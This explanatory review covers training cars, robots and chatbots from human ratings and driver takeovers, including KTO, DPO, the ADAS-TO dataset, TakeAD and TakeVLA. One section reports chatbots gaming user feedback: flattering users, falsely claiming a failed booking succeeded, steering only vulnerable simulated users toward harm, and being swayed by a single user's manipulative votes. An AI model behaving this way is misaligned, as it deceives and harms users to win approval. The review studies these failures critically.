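These rules suit someone who watches and presses a key as things happen. A car at 50 km/h covers only 3 to 8 metres in 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so a press during the ride would at least identify the right junction, which a rating at the end of the ride wouldn't do.

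### Ten minutes of feedback from untrained people

Much of the early work used ratings from small groups, which often included the algorithm's designers. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithms. Each person watched a computer player for ten minutes per game and rated how well it was doing by hovering a mouse over a scale. The games were bowling, a treasure hunt, and hide-and-seek, in which the player had to search a maze, seeing only the parts it had already explored, and catch an opponent that ran away.

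GUIDE adds the human rating at each moment to the game's reward, such as 10 points for a catch and −1 for every step. It shifts the ratings back by one second in the two maze games and by two seconds in bowling. A second network learns to imitate the person's ratings, and after ten minutes it supplies the ratings for another ten.

In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same reinforcement learning algorithm's without human feedback, and GUIDE reached that algorithm's level in half the training time. In bowling, there was little difference. *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets*, a 2024 article from Duke University's Pratt School of Engineering, describes the 30% as a gain over other human-guided methods, but the GUIDE paper reports larger gains for that comparison, up to 50% over an improved version of TAMER.

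The game already defined success but rarely awarded points, so the human ratings guided the player in between. Zhang and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for exploring and getting closer to the target, and treated its results as the upper limit for GUIDE. So where an engineer can write a good reward, ratings may add little. They are more useful for tasks such as a comfortable lane change, which is easier to recognise than to define.

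Trainers who scored higher on tests of reaction time and spatial reasoning tended to produce better players. The strength of this relationship is unclear, because the paper gives a correlation of 7.522 and correlations can't exceed 1.

### Learning from a thumbs-up alone

Few customers would rate a machine continuously for ten minutes. Most will press a thumb once or not at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a training method for language models that needs only such labels. An earlier method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, in which someone preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. For each pair, its loss is

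$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(x,y_w) - \beta\, r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

The quantity $r$ is positive when the new model, $\pi_{\text{new}}$, is more likely to give an answer than the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how quickly $\sigma$ levels off. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other answer.

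A chatbot can easily offer two answers to the same question. A car can merge into traffic only once, so its passenger has nothing to compare the merge with except memory. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) uses one labelled output at a time:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0))\big] & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r(x,y)))\big] & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

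The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad labels count. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the new model has moved from the old one overall, so a good example lowers the loss only if its probability rises by more than that.

Suppose a driving policy used to choose a certain merge with probability 0.20 and now chooses it with probability 0.30. Then $r = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. With $z_0 = 0.1$ and the other constants set to 1, the loss is about 0.42 after a thumbs-up from the passenger and 0.58 after a thumbs-down. If the probability had fallen to 0.10, the loss after a thumbs-down would be about 0.31, so training makes the disliked merge less likely.

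When $r$ is far from $z_0$, the curve is nearly flat, so an example has almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the model from some wrong labels but can also make it ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn. When people disagree and both labels have equal weight, KTO favours the majority. If 60% of passengers sharing a model like brisk merging, the other 40% may get it too.

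KTO matched or beat DPO on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. The researchers made most of the labels by splitting up existing comparisons, so these experiments provide little evidence about customers who choose whether to press a button.

A comparison also judges two outputs in the same situation, while a single rating can reflect the situation itself. A passenger stuck behind an accident may give a thumbs-down to faultless driving, and KTO would then make that driving less likely in traffic jams. KTO also needs the probability of each output. A policy that chooses among a list of candidate paths can provide this, but many robot policies produce movements by gradually refining random noise, which makes the probability hard to calculate. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models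 via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to text models that work in a similar way.

### Who bothers to rate

Suppose a taxi service gives 1,000 rides and 50 of them are bad. Passengers rate 40% of the bad rides and 2% of the good ones, and every rating is accurate. The service receives 20 ratings of bad rides and 19 of good rides, so bad rides make up 51% of the ratings, although they were 5% of the rides.

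Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing KTO's weights so that the good labels together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With 19 good and 20 bad labels, a good one would get a weight of about 1.05 to 1.6 if a bad one gets 1. This balances their influence on training but doesn't recover the true proportions. Recovering them would require counting each bad rating as 2.5 rides and each good one as 50, which gives the original 50 bad and 950 good rides. The service would need to know that passengers rate 40% of bad rides and 2% of good ones, and it can find those rates only by judging a random sample of rides in some other way. Even then, the training data on 950 good rides would come from only 19 passengers.

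An update can also look better than it is because of a change in which passengers leave ratings. If a new version cuts the number of bad rides from 50 to 25, the share of bad ratings falls from 51% to about 34%. The same drop occurs if the driving stays the same but 4% of satisfied passengers leave a rating instead of 2% because the app is friendlier.

Positive ratings can also be biased. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart-shaped "love" reactions that users can give to messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, where people often used them to say a warm goodbye. A model trained on these reactions learns partly which conversations attract hearts, regardless of the quality of the answers.

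### Chatbots trained on user reactions

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight placed on predicted love reactions. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate weight raised love reactions by 9.7% and the higher weight raised them by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight rose, and safety scores fell in both of these versions. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and with too much weight on reactions it repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The model that predicted reactions sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

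OpenAI had a similar problem with a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

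The update combined several changes, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is better evidence that testing can miss this kind of problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, as did a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it. The trial partly measured user approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win, so it was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong thing.

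Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained chatbots with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to news of the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

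In another task, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and only some of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy task, adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. None of these experiments involved real users, so they can't show how often such behaviour would appear in a product.

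### From chatbots to cars and robots

A laundry robot could have a problem much like the one in the booking task. If someone rates the robot by the look of the folded pile, it gets the same thumbs-up for hiding a crumpled shirt in the middle as for folding the shirt. Training on those ratings could reinforce hiding shirts, even if no one intended it. Short-term approval is also a problem for self-driving cars, because a passenger in a hurry may give a good rating to a car that follows too closely, and nothing bad happens on most such rides.

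Other parts of the chatbot evidence apply less well to self-driving cars. A driving policy can't flatter anyone, and it normally receives no description of the passenger that would help it tell who is easy to please. Its makers can also measure much of what matters, such as distances to other road users and the force of braking, without asking people. Rewards based on these measurements would limit what a policy could gain by pleasing passengers, although OpenAI's experience suggests that adding a rating reward can weaken the other rewards.

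Physical machines also produce fewer ratings. Han and colleagues used a training set of a million examples, including 100,000 with a love reaction. If 0.1% of rides received a positive rating, a taxi service would need 100 million rides to collect that many. During training, their chatbot could also try four answers to the same prompt, but a car outside a simulator gets only one attempt at each junction.

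There is little public evidence on ratings of robots in everyday use. *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment, in which a small talking robot gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, it learned which of six combinations of speaking speed and level of detail to use. The robot kept a tally of successes and failures for each combination. To choose one, it drew a random success rate for each combination, consistent with that combination's tally, and used the one with the highest draw. Rarely tried combinations have uncertain success rates, so they still sometimes get the highest draw.

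Song and colleagues compared three definitions of success, with 480 encounters for each: a visitor's rating of 6 or 7 out of 7, a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye, and a conversation that lasted at least two exchanges. They did not count a rating of 5 as a success because visitors in their earlier studies had rated generously, and including it would have made most encounters successes. The robot learned to favour different ways of speaking under each definition.

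The experiment can't show whether learning improved the service, because Song and colleagues tested randomly chosen settings mostly on holidays, when the visitors were different. Choosing among six prepared ways of speaking is also far simpler than retraining the model that moves an arm or steers a car. Robot makers do train on judgments of physical work, as in Physical Intelligence's RECAP method, but these judgments record whether a whole attempt succeeded, not what customers thought of it. Robotaxi passengers can rate their rides, but outsiders can't tell from this whether the ratings train the driving policy.

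### Careless and hostile raters

A user who presses buttons at random adds noise that more data can average out, but one who always gives three stars, or rates only delays, adds a bias that more of the same data won't remove. Hostile raters choose their ratings to sway the result, and they have the most influence where few other people rate. In the taxi example, which covers 1,000 rides, one person who submitted ten false complaints would raise the share of bad ratings from 51% to 61%.

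*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user's prompts and votes can change how a shared, feedback-trained chatbot behaves for all its users. Limiting how much each account can contribute would help against this, though less against a coordinated group. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) works on mathematical guarantees for systems that learn while an attacker adapts to them. Its test on human feedback used a simple linear model of how helpful people found chatbot answers, so guarantees for a large driving policy are probably some way off.

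If a company discovers a hostile user after training, it has to remove that person's influence from the model. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) studies this problem for users' corrections in two simulated tasks. One simulated user wants objects placed just outside the target area, so a robot that follows this user fails the task. To do the same for ratings, a company would need a record of who gave each rating and which model versions were trained on it, which conflicts with collecting feedback anonymously.

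## When and why drivers take over: road recordings and interviews

Most drivers never rate their car, but the car can record what they do each time they take over from its driver assistance. Researchers have collected thousands of these recordings on public roads. The recordings show precisely when a driver acted and how the car moved afterwards, but they reveal little about why the driver acted, so other researchers have asked drivers for their reasons.

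### The ADAS-TO recordings

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a public dataset of 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers, 2,585 drives and 99 car models. The cars carried openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In about two-thirds of the clips, the manufacturer's own system drove and openpilot only recorded. In the rest, openpilot drove. The driver had to supervise both kinds of system.

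Wang and Zhou chose where to cut the clips by searching each drive's log for moments when the assistance switched from on to off, ignoring brief flickers in the signal. Each clip runs from 10 seconds before the switch to 10 seconds after it and combines video of the road ahead with the car's speed, the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, and the position of the vehicle in front. The clips don't include video of the driver. Wang and Zhou call every such switch a takeover, although the log doesn't always show whether the driver or the system started it.

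Software then flagged likely turns, lane changes and stops, and reviewers checked the video and signals. They kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. Nearly all of the 10,240 clips they left out show a planned manoeuvre, such as a turn, a lane change or a stop at a red light, and a few hundred have an unclear context. The excluded clips can't all be counted as needless takeovers, because a driver who wants to turn off the main road has to take over from a system that can only follow it. The remaining clips aren't all necessary takeovers either, because they still include any that drivers made on a straight road for no good reason.

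The same filter would work badly for a driving policy that is supposed to make turns by itself, because a takeover at a junction may be the failure its makers are looking for.

The labels are also uncertain. In a blind check of 325 clips, the second label matched the first for 79.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance, was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and Zhou didn't record who reviewed which clip, so some reviewers may have been checking their own labels.

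### Before and after the logged switch

In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the logged disengagement. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, or about two metres at 100 km/h, and part of it may come from how each car processes its signals.

Even a gap this small can matter in training. RLIF, which treats interventions as penalties, assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention. If the policy plans ten times a second, that step includes the last 0.08 seconds before the switch. Engineers who treat the switch as the start of the intervention could penalise braking that the driver had already begun.

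What counts as a takeover also depends on the car. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the US road-safety institute IIHS, explains that Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car. So the same small correction can be logged as a disengagement in a Tesla but not in a Ford. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) found that even slight steering or speed changes ended Autopilot's control, though it studied only two drivers.

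The most dangerous moment often comes after the driver takes over. Time-to-collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so a car that is 40 metres behind a lorry and 10 m/s faster has four seconds. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

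Drivers didn't necessarily make things worse. A driver's braking takes time to build up, and until it is strong enough, time-to-collision keeps falling. If $s$ is the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, then

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Time-to-collision rises only when $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$. The car behind the lorry would have to brake firmly, at more than $10^2/40 = 2.5$ m/s². Selecting events in which the car was still closing in also makes a later minimum more likely. Among all 3,827 takeovers with measurements on both sides of the switch, the share was 62.5%.

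To turn the lorry example into a timeline, suppose the car approaches at a steady speed and, after the switch, the driver's braking increases evenly to 4 m/s² over two seconds. When the driver decided is a guess, because the recordings don't show it.

| Time from the switch | What happens | Gap | Time-to-collision | How a training label can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 s | The car closes on the lorry without slowing down | 90 m | 9.0 s | Nobody has intervened, so the policy's action counts as approved |
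| About −1 s | The driver decides to brake | 50 m | 5.0 s | The log has no trace of the decision, so the policy's action still counts as approved |
| −0.08 s | The driver presses the brake while the assistance is on | 41 m | 4.1 s | The driver's braking counts as the policy's action |
| 0 s | The log switches to manual driving | 40 m | 4.0 s | An engineer takes this as the moment of the mistake |
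| +1.3 s | The braking becomes strong enough to raise the time-to-collision | 28 m | 3.3 s | The lowest value falls within the correction, which then looks worse than the policy's driving |
| +3.5 s | The car stops closing on the lorry | 18 m | None | Later driving, such as overtaking, counts as part of the correction |

The error in the first row is probably the most harmful, because the policy should have slowed down well before anyone intervened. Some training methods shift the correction to an earlier time for this reason. Wang and Zhou's data offer one way to estimate how much earlier. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 takeovers after which the driver kept following the same vehicle. Leaving out a short delay, it is

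$$\text{braking} = 3.21\; v^{0.74}\, s^{-0.22}\, \frac{c}{s}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. At 25 m/s, which is 90 km/h, the formula gives 3.9 m/s² at the switch and 1.4 m/s² five seconds earlier. By that standard, the car in the table should already have been slowing down gently in the first row. The model describes an average driver who has just taken over, and such a driver may brake harder than someone who has been driving all along.

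Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster than it would have under this model. The ratio $c/s$, which Wang and Zhou call looming, is the inverse of time-to-collision. When it was 0.01 per second above the model's value, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. But this excess barely helped to predict takeovers, raising the accuracy score from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measurements of speed and distance apparently miss much of what prompts a takeover.

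Sometimes even those measurements are wrong. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as a time-to-collision below two seconds or a sudden swerve. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was visible in the video, but the log omitted it, recorded it late or didn't match the video. Engineers who computed labels from the log alone could conclude that the driver had braked for no reason.

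### How often drivers take over by choice

Earlier studies also found that drivers start most takeovers themselves. Many of these studies use recordings from the Advanced Vehicle Technology programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which equips ordinary drivers' cars with cameras and sensors. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) cites two of them for the finding that drivers start takeovers much more often than the system requests them. The first is *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020). In the second, Gershon and colleagues (2021) sorted 428 disengagements of Super Cruise by whether they involved a route decision, a manoeuvre or moment-to-moment control. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*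 draws on another 290 disengagements, all of them non-critical and started by the driver.

*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) grouped 739 takeovers from the MIT recordings by how the car moved in the following ten seconds. In 63% of them, the car carried on at about 100 km/h with little braking or steering. Another 23% involved stronger braking, and nearly half of those came within a minute of leaving the highway. About 100 takeovers happened at unusually low speeds and led to hard acceleration or sharp steering. A 2026 summary with the same title from Seeing Machines, which employs most of the researchers, attributes these mainly to unwanted braking or steering by the system while the car was behind a slow one. All 16 drivers were men, and the researchers inferred the causes from the recordings without asking them.

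Estimates of how often people take over vary with the definition. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, derive a rate of one voluntary takeover every four miles from a 2018 study. Schwager and colleagues recorded an intervention every 1.3 kilometres, about five times as often, but they also counted changes drivers made to the set speed with a lever.

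If most takeovers are voluntary and many are planned, a carmaker that treats every takeover as an error will penalise much acceptable driving. Filtering out takeovers at turns and exits helps, but it can't distinguish a driver who prevented a crash from one who was merely uncomfortable.

### The reasons drivers give

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot, most of whom also had the beta version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. Many took over because they expected the car to make a mistake and didn't want to wait to find out. When traffic slowed, one driver usually braked before the car did, despite being "pretty sure it would stop". Another thought the car could probably take corners safely but complained that "it doesn't drive like me".

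Discomfort of this kind may build up gradually. In Zhong and colleagues' model, distrust accumulates with the difference between the car's driving and the driver's own, and the driver takes over when that distrust crosses a threshold. If that is right, the last seconds before a takeover may contain nothing unusual, and a method that attributes the takeover only to those seconds will miss the cause.

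Other reasons were social. One driver switched FSD off near a woman with a dog, fearing that the car would make a clumsy turn in front of them, although it probably wouldn't have hit them. Another said they took over mostly because they worried about how the car's creeping would make other drivers feel. Several interviewees didn't use the system with their families in the car, and one said his wife had threatened to divorce him if he used it again when she was with him.

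On the front camera, the takeover near the dog walker could easily look as if the driver had prevented an accident. A policy trained on it might learn to keep further away from pedestrians, even though the driver's complaint was about awkward steering. A takeover made out of embarrassment can still reveal a real fault, since a car that confuses people at a crossing needs fixing. Takeovers made for the sake of a nervous passenger are harder to learn from, because the driver might have accepted the same driving when alone.

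Some takeovers were unrelated to how well the system drove. Some interviewees took over because they were in a hurry or enjoyed driving. Others switched the system off by accident when they nudged the wheel to prove their hands were on it.

The interviews can't show how common each reason for taking over is. Nordhoff and De Winter report reasons that came up at least five times, but people may remember a frightening swerve better than routine takeovers before a motorway exit. The researchers recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% of the interviewees were men and 30% were engineers. The interviewees also described early versions of FSD that Tesla has since replaced. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, sorts the reasons from the same 103 interviews into 35 subcategories, a useful list of what a takeover label might have to distinguish.

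Schwager and colleagues avoided some of the problems of memory by asking for reasons during the drive. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars that controlled their own speed but left the steering to the driver. After each intervention, the driver recorded a voice note explaining what had happened and what they had wanted the car to do. The result was 3,335 interventions in 93 hours of driving. With each driver weighted equally, the reasons were:

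| Reason | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The driver preferred a different speed or timing | 53.7% |
| The traffic situation was beyond the system's abilities | 27.7% |
| The system had wrong information about signs, the map or other vehicles | 12.3% |
| The driver intervened by accident | 2.3% |
| Other or unknown | 3.7% |

The most common interventions due to personal preference were speed changes on straight roads, and in about 85% of these the driver wanted to go faster than the legal limit. A shared model that copied these interventions would learn to speed, and it would impose some drivers' habits on everyone else. For example, six of the 17 drivers accounted for over 80% of the times someone braked later than the car for a lower speed limit, while most of the others seemed content with the car's timing.

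Drivers who intervened more often tended to be less satisfied with the system. The correlation between interventions per minute and satisfaction was −0.60, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. All 17 drivers agreed that needing fewer interventions would make them more satisfied. The correlation was weaker and not statistically significant for interventions in situations the system wasn't built to handle, perhaps because drivers don't blame the system for those. With only 17 drivers, the difference between the two correlations could be chance. The study also can't show that reducing interventions would raise satisfaction, since drivers who dislike the system for other reasons may intervene more.

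Of the 17 volunteers, three were neutral about the driving they had left alone and one was dissatisfied with it. Even though researchers had told them to intervene freely, a lack of intervention didn't always mean approval.

### Where drivers switch the automation on

A driver can take over only when the automation is on, and drivers choose when to use it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for its application to offer FSD in Europe, acknowledges that this choice may affect its comparisons between FSD and manual driving. Tesla separates the comparisons by road type but doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

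According to the page, highways accounted for 63% of the miles that Teslas with the company's Hardware 4 computer drove on FSD in North America in 2025. The share was 46% for manual driving in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Local access roads made up 4% of the FSD miles and 11% of the manual ones. Takeovers from such a fleet will therefore under-represent residential streets relative to how much people drive on them.

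The interviews suggest that drivers also decide whether to use FSD based on the situation. Some of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees avoided it in heavy traffic or on unfamiliar roads, and some switched it off when they were tired because supervising it took too much attention. Tesla reports 67% fewer fatigue events on highways with FSD than with manual driving and presents this as evidence that its driver monitoring works. But if tired people prefer to drive themselves, at least part of the difference would appear even without monitoring.

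Drivers' choices can also distort takeover counts after a software update. Several interviewees stopped using FSD after a bad release, while others tried each new version on the same difficult stretches of road. Takeovers could therefore fall after a worse release, because the drivers who disliked it most had switched it off, or rise for a while after a better one, as people tested its limits. A carmaker that judges updates by the number of takeovers would need to compare the same roads and drivers before and after each update.

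ADAS-TO has its own selection problem, because many of its recordings come from people who chose to install openpilot and share their data, and a few drivers contribute heavily. In the main analysis of what precedes a disengagement, five drivers supplied 75 of the 308 events. Wang and Zhou found a similar link with excess looming when they repeated the analysis without these five, but the mix of roads and driving habits in the clips might still depend on them.

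### Takeovers that never happened

How many necessary takeovers drivers miss depends on how closely they watch the road, and the evidence on how closely they watch is mixed. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a US government project from 2015 to 2018, followed 120 drivers and found behaviour consistent with active supervision. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers in a later study lost focus with a Volvo system that steers and controls speed. Drivers who used cruise control alone were less likely to lose focus than when they drove manually. Schwager and colleagues' drivers also had to steer, so they probably missed fewer necessary takeovers than drivers of a car that steers itself.

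In more recent figures from Tesla, the driver-monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of 513 million FSD lane changes in North America. Before 0.6% of the lane changes, it had asked the driver to look at the road. Tesla cites these low shares as a sign of high attentiveness, but 2.5% is about 13 million lane changes. Drivers were presumably inattentive during more lane changes than that, because people can look away briefly, or watch the road while thinking about something else, without setting off a warning. Tesla also reports that over 90% of drivers in Europe checked a mirror, a side window or the screen before the car crossed into another lane. Those drivers were in the company's engineering cars, so the result may not hold for customers.

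Wang and Zhou's data may include some missed takeovers. They used their prediction model as an alarm for the first three seconds after a car starts closing on the vehicle ahead. At one setting, the alarm caught 148 of 308 takeovers. It also went off in 67 of 1,268 approaches during which the assistance stayed on and the driver did nothing. Wang and Zhou count these 67 as false alarms, but a more attentive driver might have taken over in some of them. In others, the car may have been handling the approach well. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know at least where the driver was looking, which ADAS-TO doesn't record.

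## Driving experiments with takeovers in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can rerun a scene without the takeover and see whether the car crashes, without endangering anyone. They can also replace the human driver with a program. This helps with methods like DAgger, because DAgger needs an expert that can answer a very large number of queries, as *OPTED* (2026) points out. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) also had a more practical reason to use simulation, since they knew of no public collection of takeovers to train on.

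Most of these experiments use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and Bench2Drive, a test that runs in it. The test's 220 routes cover 44 kinds of difficult situation, such as merging into traffic or meeting a pedestrian who runs out from behind a stopped car. The success rate is the share of routes a policy completes on time without breaking a rule. The driving score, out of 100, rises with the distance covered and falls with infractions. Every policy drives the same routes, so the scores are easier to compare than takeover counts from different fleets.

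### TakeAD: imitation, then preferences

The expert in TakeAD is PDM-Lite, a rule-based driving program. It has no cameras and doesn't need them, because the simulator supplies the exact position and speed of every road user, along with the map and the signs. PDM-Lite scores 96.25 on Bench2Drive. The policy it corrects works from camera images and scored 61.82 before any training on takeovers. Each round of that training has five steps:

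1. The policy drives training routes of the kinds it handles worst, while PDM-Lite works out in the background what it would do.
2. PDM-Lite takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision, or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount.
3. The researchers discard the few clips in which PDM-Lite itself crashed, left the route or got stuck.
4. The policy learns to imitate the remaining corrections, mixed with all its earlier training data, as in DAgger.
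5. The policy then trains on this round's corrections alone, using a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO).

A takeover supplies two actions in the same situation $x$, which take the place of a chatbot's two answers to one prompt. The policy was about to take action $a^-$, and the expert took action $a^+$ instead. The DPO loss falls when training raises the probability of the expert's action by a larger factor than that of the policy's action. Imitation also makes the expert's action more likely, but it doesn't single out the action that caused the takeover.

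Liu and colleagues use a variant called SimPO, which leaves out DPO's comparison with the old policy, and add a correction of their own:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a^+ \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(a^- \mid x) - \gamma\big) + \log \sigma(-\gamma)$$

Here $\sigma$ and $\beta$ work as in DPO, $a^-$ is the action the policy currently ranks first, and $\gamma$ is a small margin. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.6 to driving on and 0.1 to braking, and the expert brakes. With $\beta = \gamma = 0.1$, as in TakeAD, the loss is about 0.10. Training shifts probability towards braking until braking ranks first. Then $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the same action, the loss is zero and the policy stops changing. Like KTO, the method needs a probability for every action. TakeAD's policy chooses from 4,096 ready-made paths and a few fixed settings for the pedals and steering.

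After four rounds, the driving score rose from 61.82 to 71.39 and the success rate from 25% to 41%. A fifth round brought no further gain. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model, which can detect a traffic light but not its colour. In a single round, imitation alone raised the success rate to 29.8%, preference training alone to 33.2%, and the two together to 34.9%.

Part of the driving score comes from a rule unrelated to takeovers. The policy tended to stay put after stopping, so the researchers added a rule that presses the throttle when the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle in front. The rule raised the driving score by 5.5 points, more than the 4.0 points from the first round of takeover training. It also led to more infractions and did not change the success rate, so the driving score alone is a poor measure of safety.

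### TakeVLA: using the second before the takeover

TakeAD learns from what happens after the expert takes over. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, also use the pre-takeover window. Their method, TakeVLA, starts from SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that writes a short sentence about what to do next and then plans a path and speed to match. PDM-Lite is again the expert, and it takes over in three cases:

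- SimLingo is following another vehicle and fails for half a second to slow down when the expert would.
- The car will hit something within one second if everyone keeps their present speed and direction.
- The car is stuck in dense traffic because it has missed its chances to change lanes.

The expert then drives for 2.5 seconds, and the model learns to copy it. There is no expert driving to copy in the second before the takeover, so Gao and colleagues write a sentence based on the cause, which they can do only because the program logs why it took over. For example, they replace a mild instruction to slow down behind another vehicle with an order to stop now to avoid a collision. The model learns to produce this warning a second early and relies on the link it has already learned between sentences and actions to brake.

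In the last stage, the model trains in reconstructed takeover scenes. Each is a two-second simulation without images, in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The model makes eight attempts at a scene, and training favours those that score above the average. An attempt loses points for every metre between its path and the expert's, and 30 points for each time step in which it overlaps another vehicle. Gao and colleagues present this as a way to go beyond fitting the expert's preferences. But if the expert's path had no collisions, an exact copy of it earns the highest possible reward, so exploration mostly leads the model back to that path.

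After three rounds, TakeVLA scored 89.72 on Bench2Drive, 4.93 points more than SimLingo, and its success rate had risen from 65% to 74%. Its average time-to-collision rose 11.76%, from 7.23 seconds to about 8.1. That average covers every road user within 100 metres that the car is approaching, so a car can raise it by slowing down behind distant traffic, even if this prevents no crashes.

It is less clear which parts of the method caused the improvement. In the first round, copying the corrections added 1.4 points to the driving score, and the sharper sentences, the early warnings and the practice scenes each added about half a point. SimLingo's score has a standard deviation of 0.95 points, so the half-point gains could be due to chance. However, time-to-collision rose by almost half a second when Gao and colleagues added the early warnings.

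The model drove best when a fifth of its training examples came from takeovers and worst when all of them did. A carmaker's policy might therefore lose some of its ordinary driving skill if it were retrained only on takeovers.

### Does the program take over at the right moment?

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program that knows everything about the scene takes over exactly when necessary. They let a version of SimLingo drive until it crashed and noted when each takeover trigger would have fired. They had 276 stretches of driving that ended in a crash and 699 that didn't.

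| Trigger | First fired in the last 2 s before the crash | First fired earlier | Never fired | Fired although no crash followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering differs from the expert's (TakeAD) | 39 | 235 | 2 | 618 of 699 |
| Car fails to slow when the expert would (TakeVLA) | 14 | 259 | 3 | 660 of 699 |
| Collision predicted at constant speed (TakeVLA) | 138 | 133 | 5 | 416 of 699 |
| Braking won't prevent the crash but another manoeuvre might (RoG-DAgger) | 180 | 40 | 56 | 204 of 699 |

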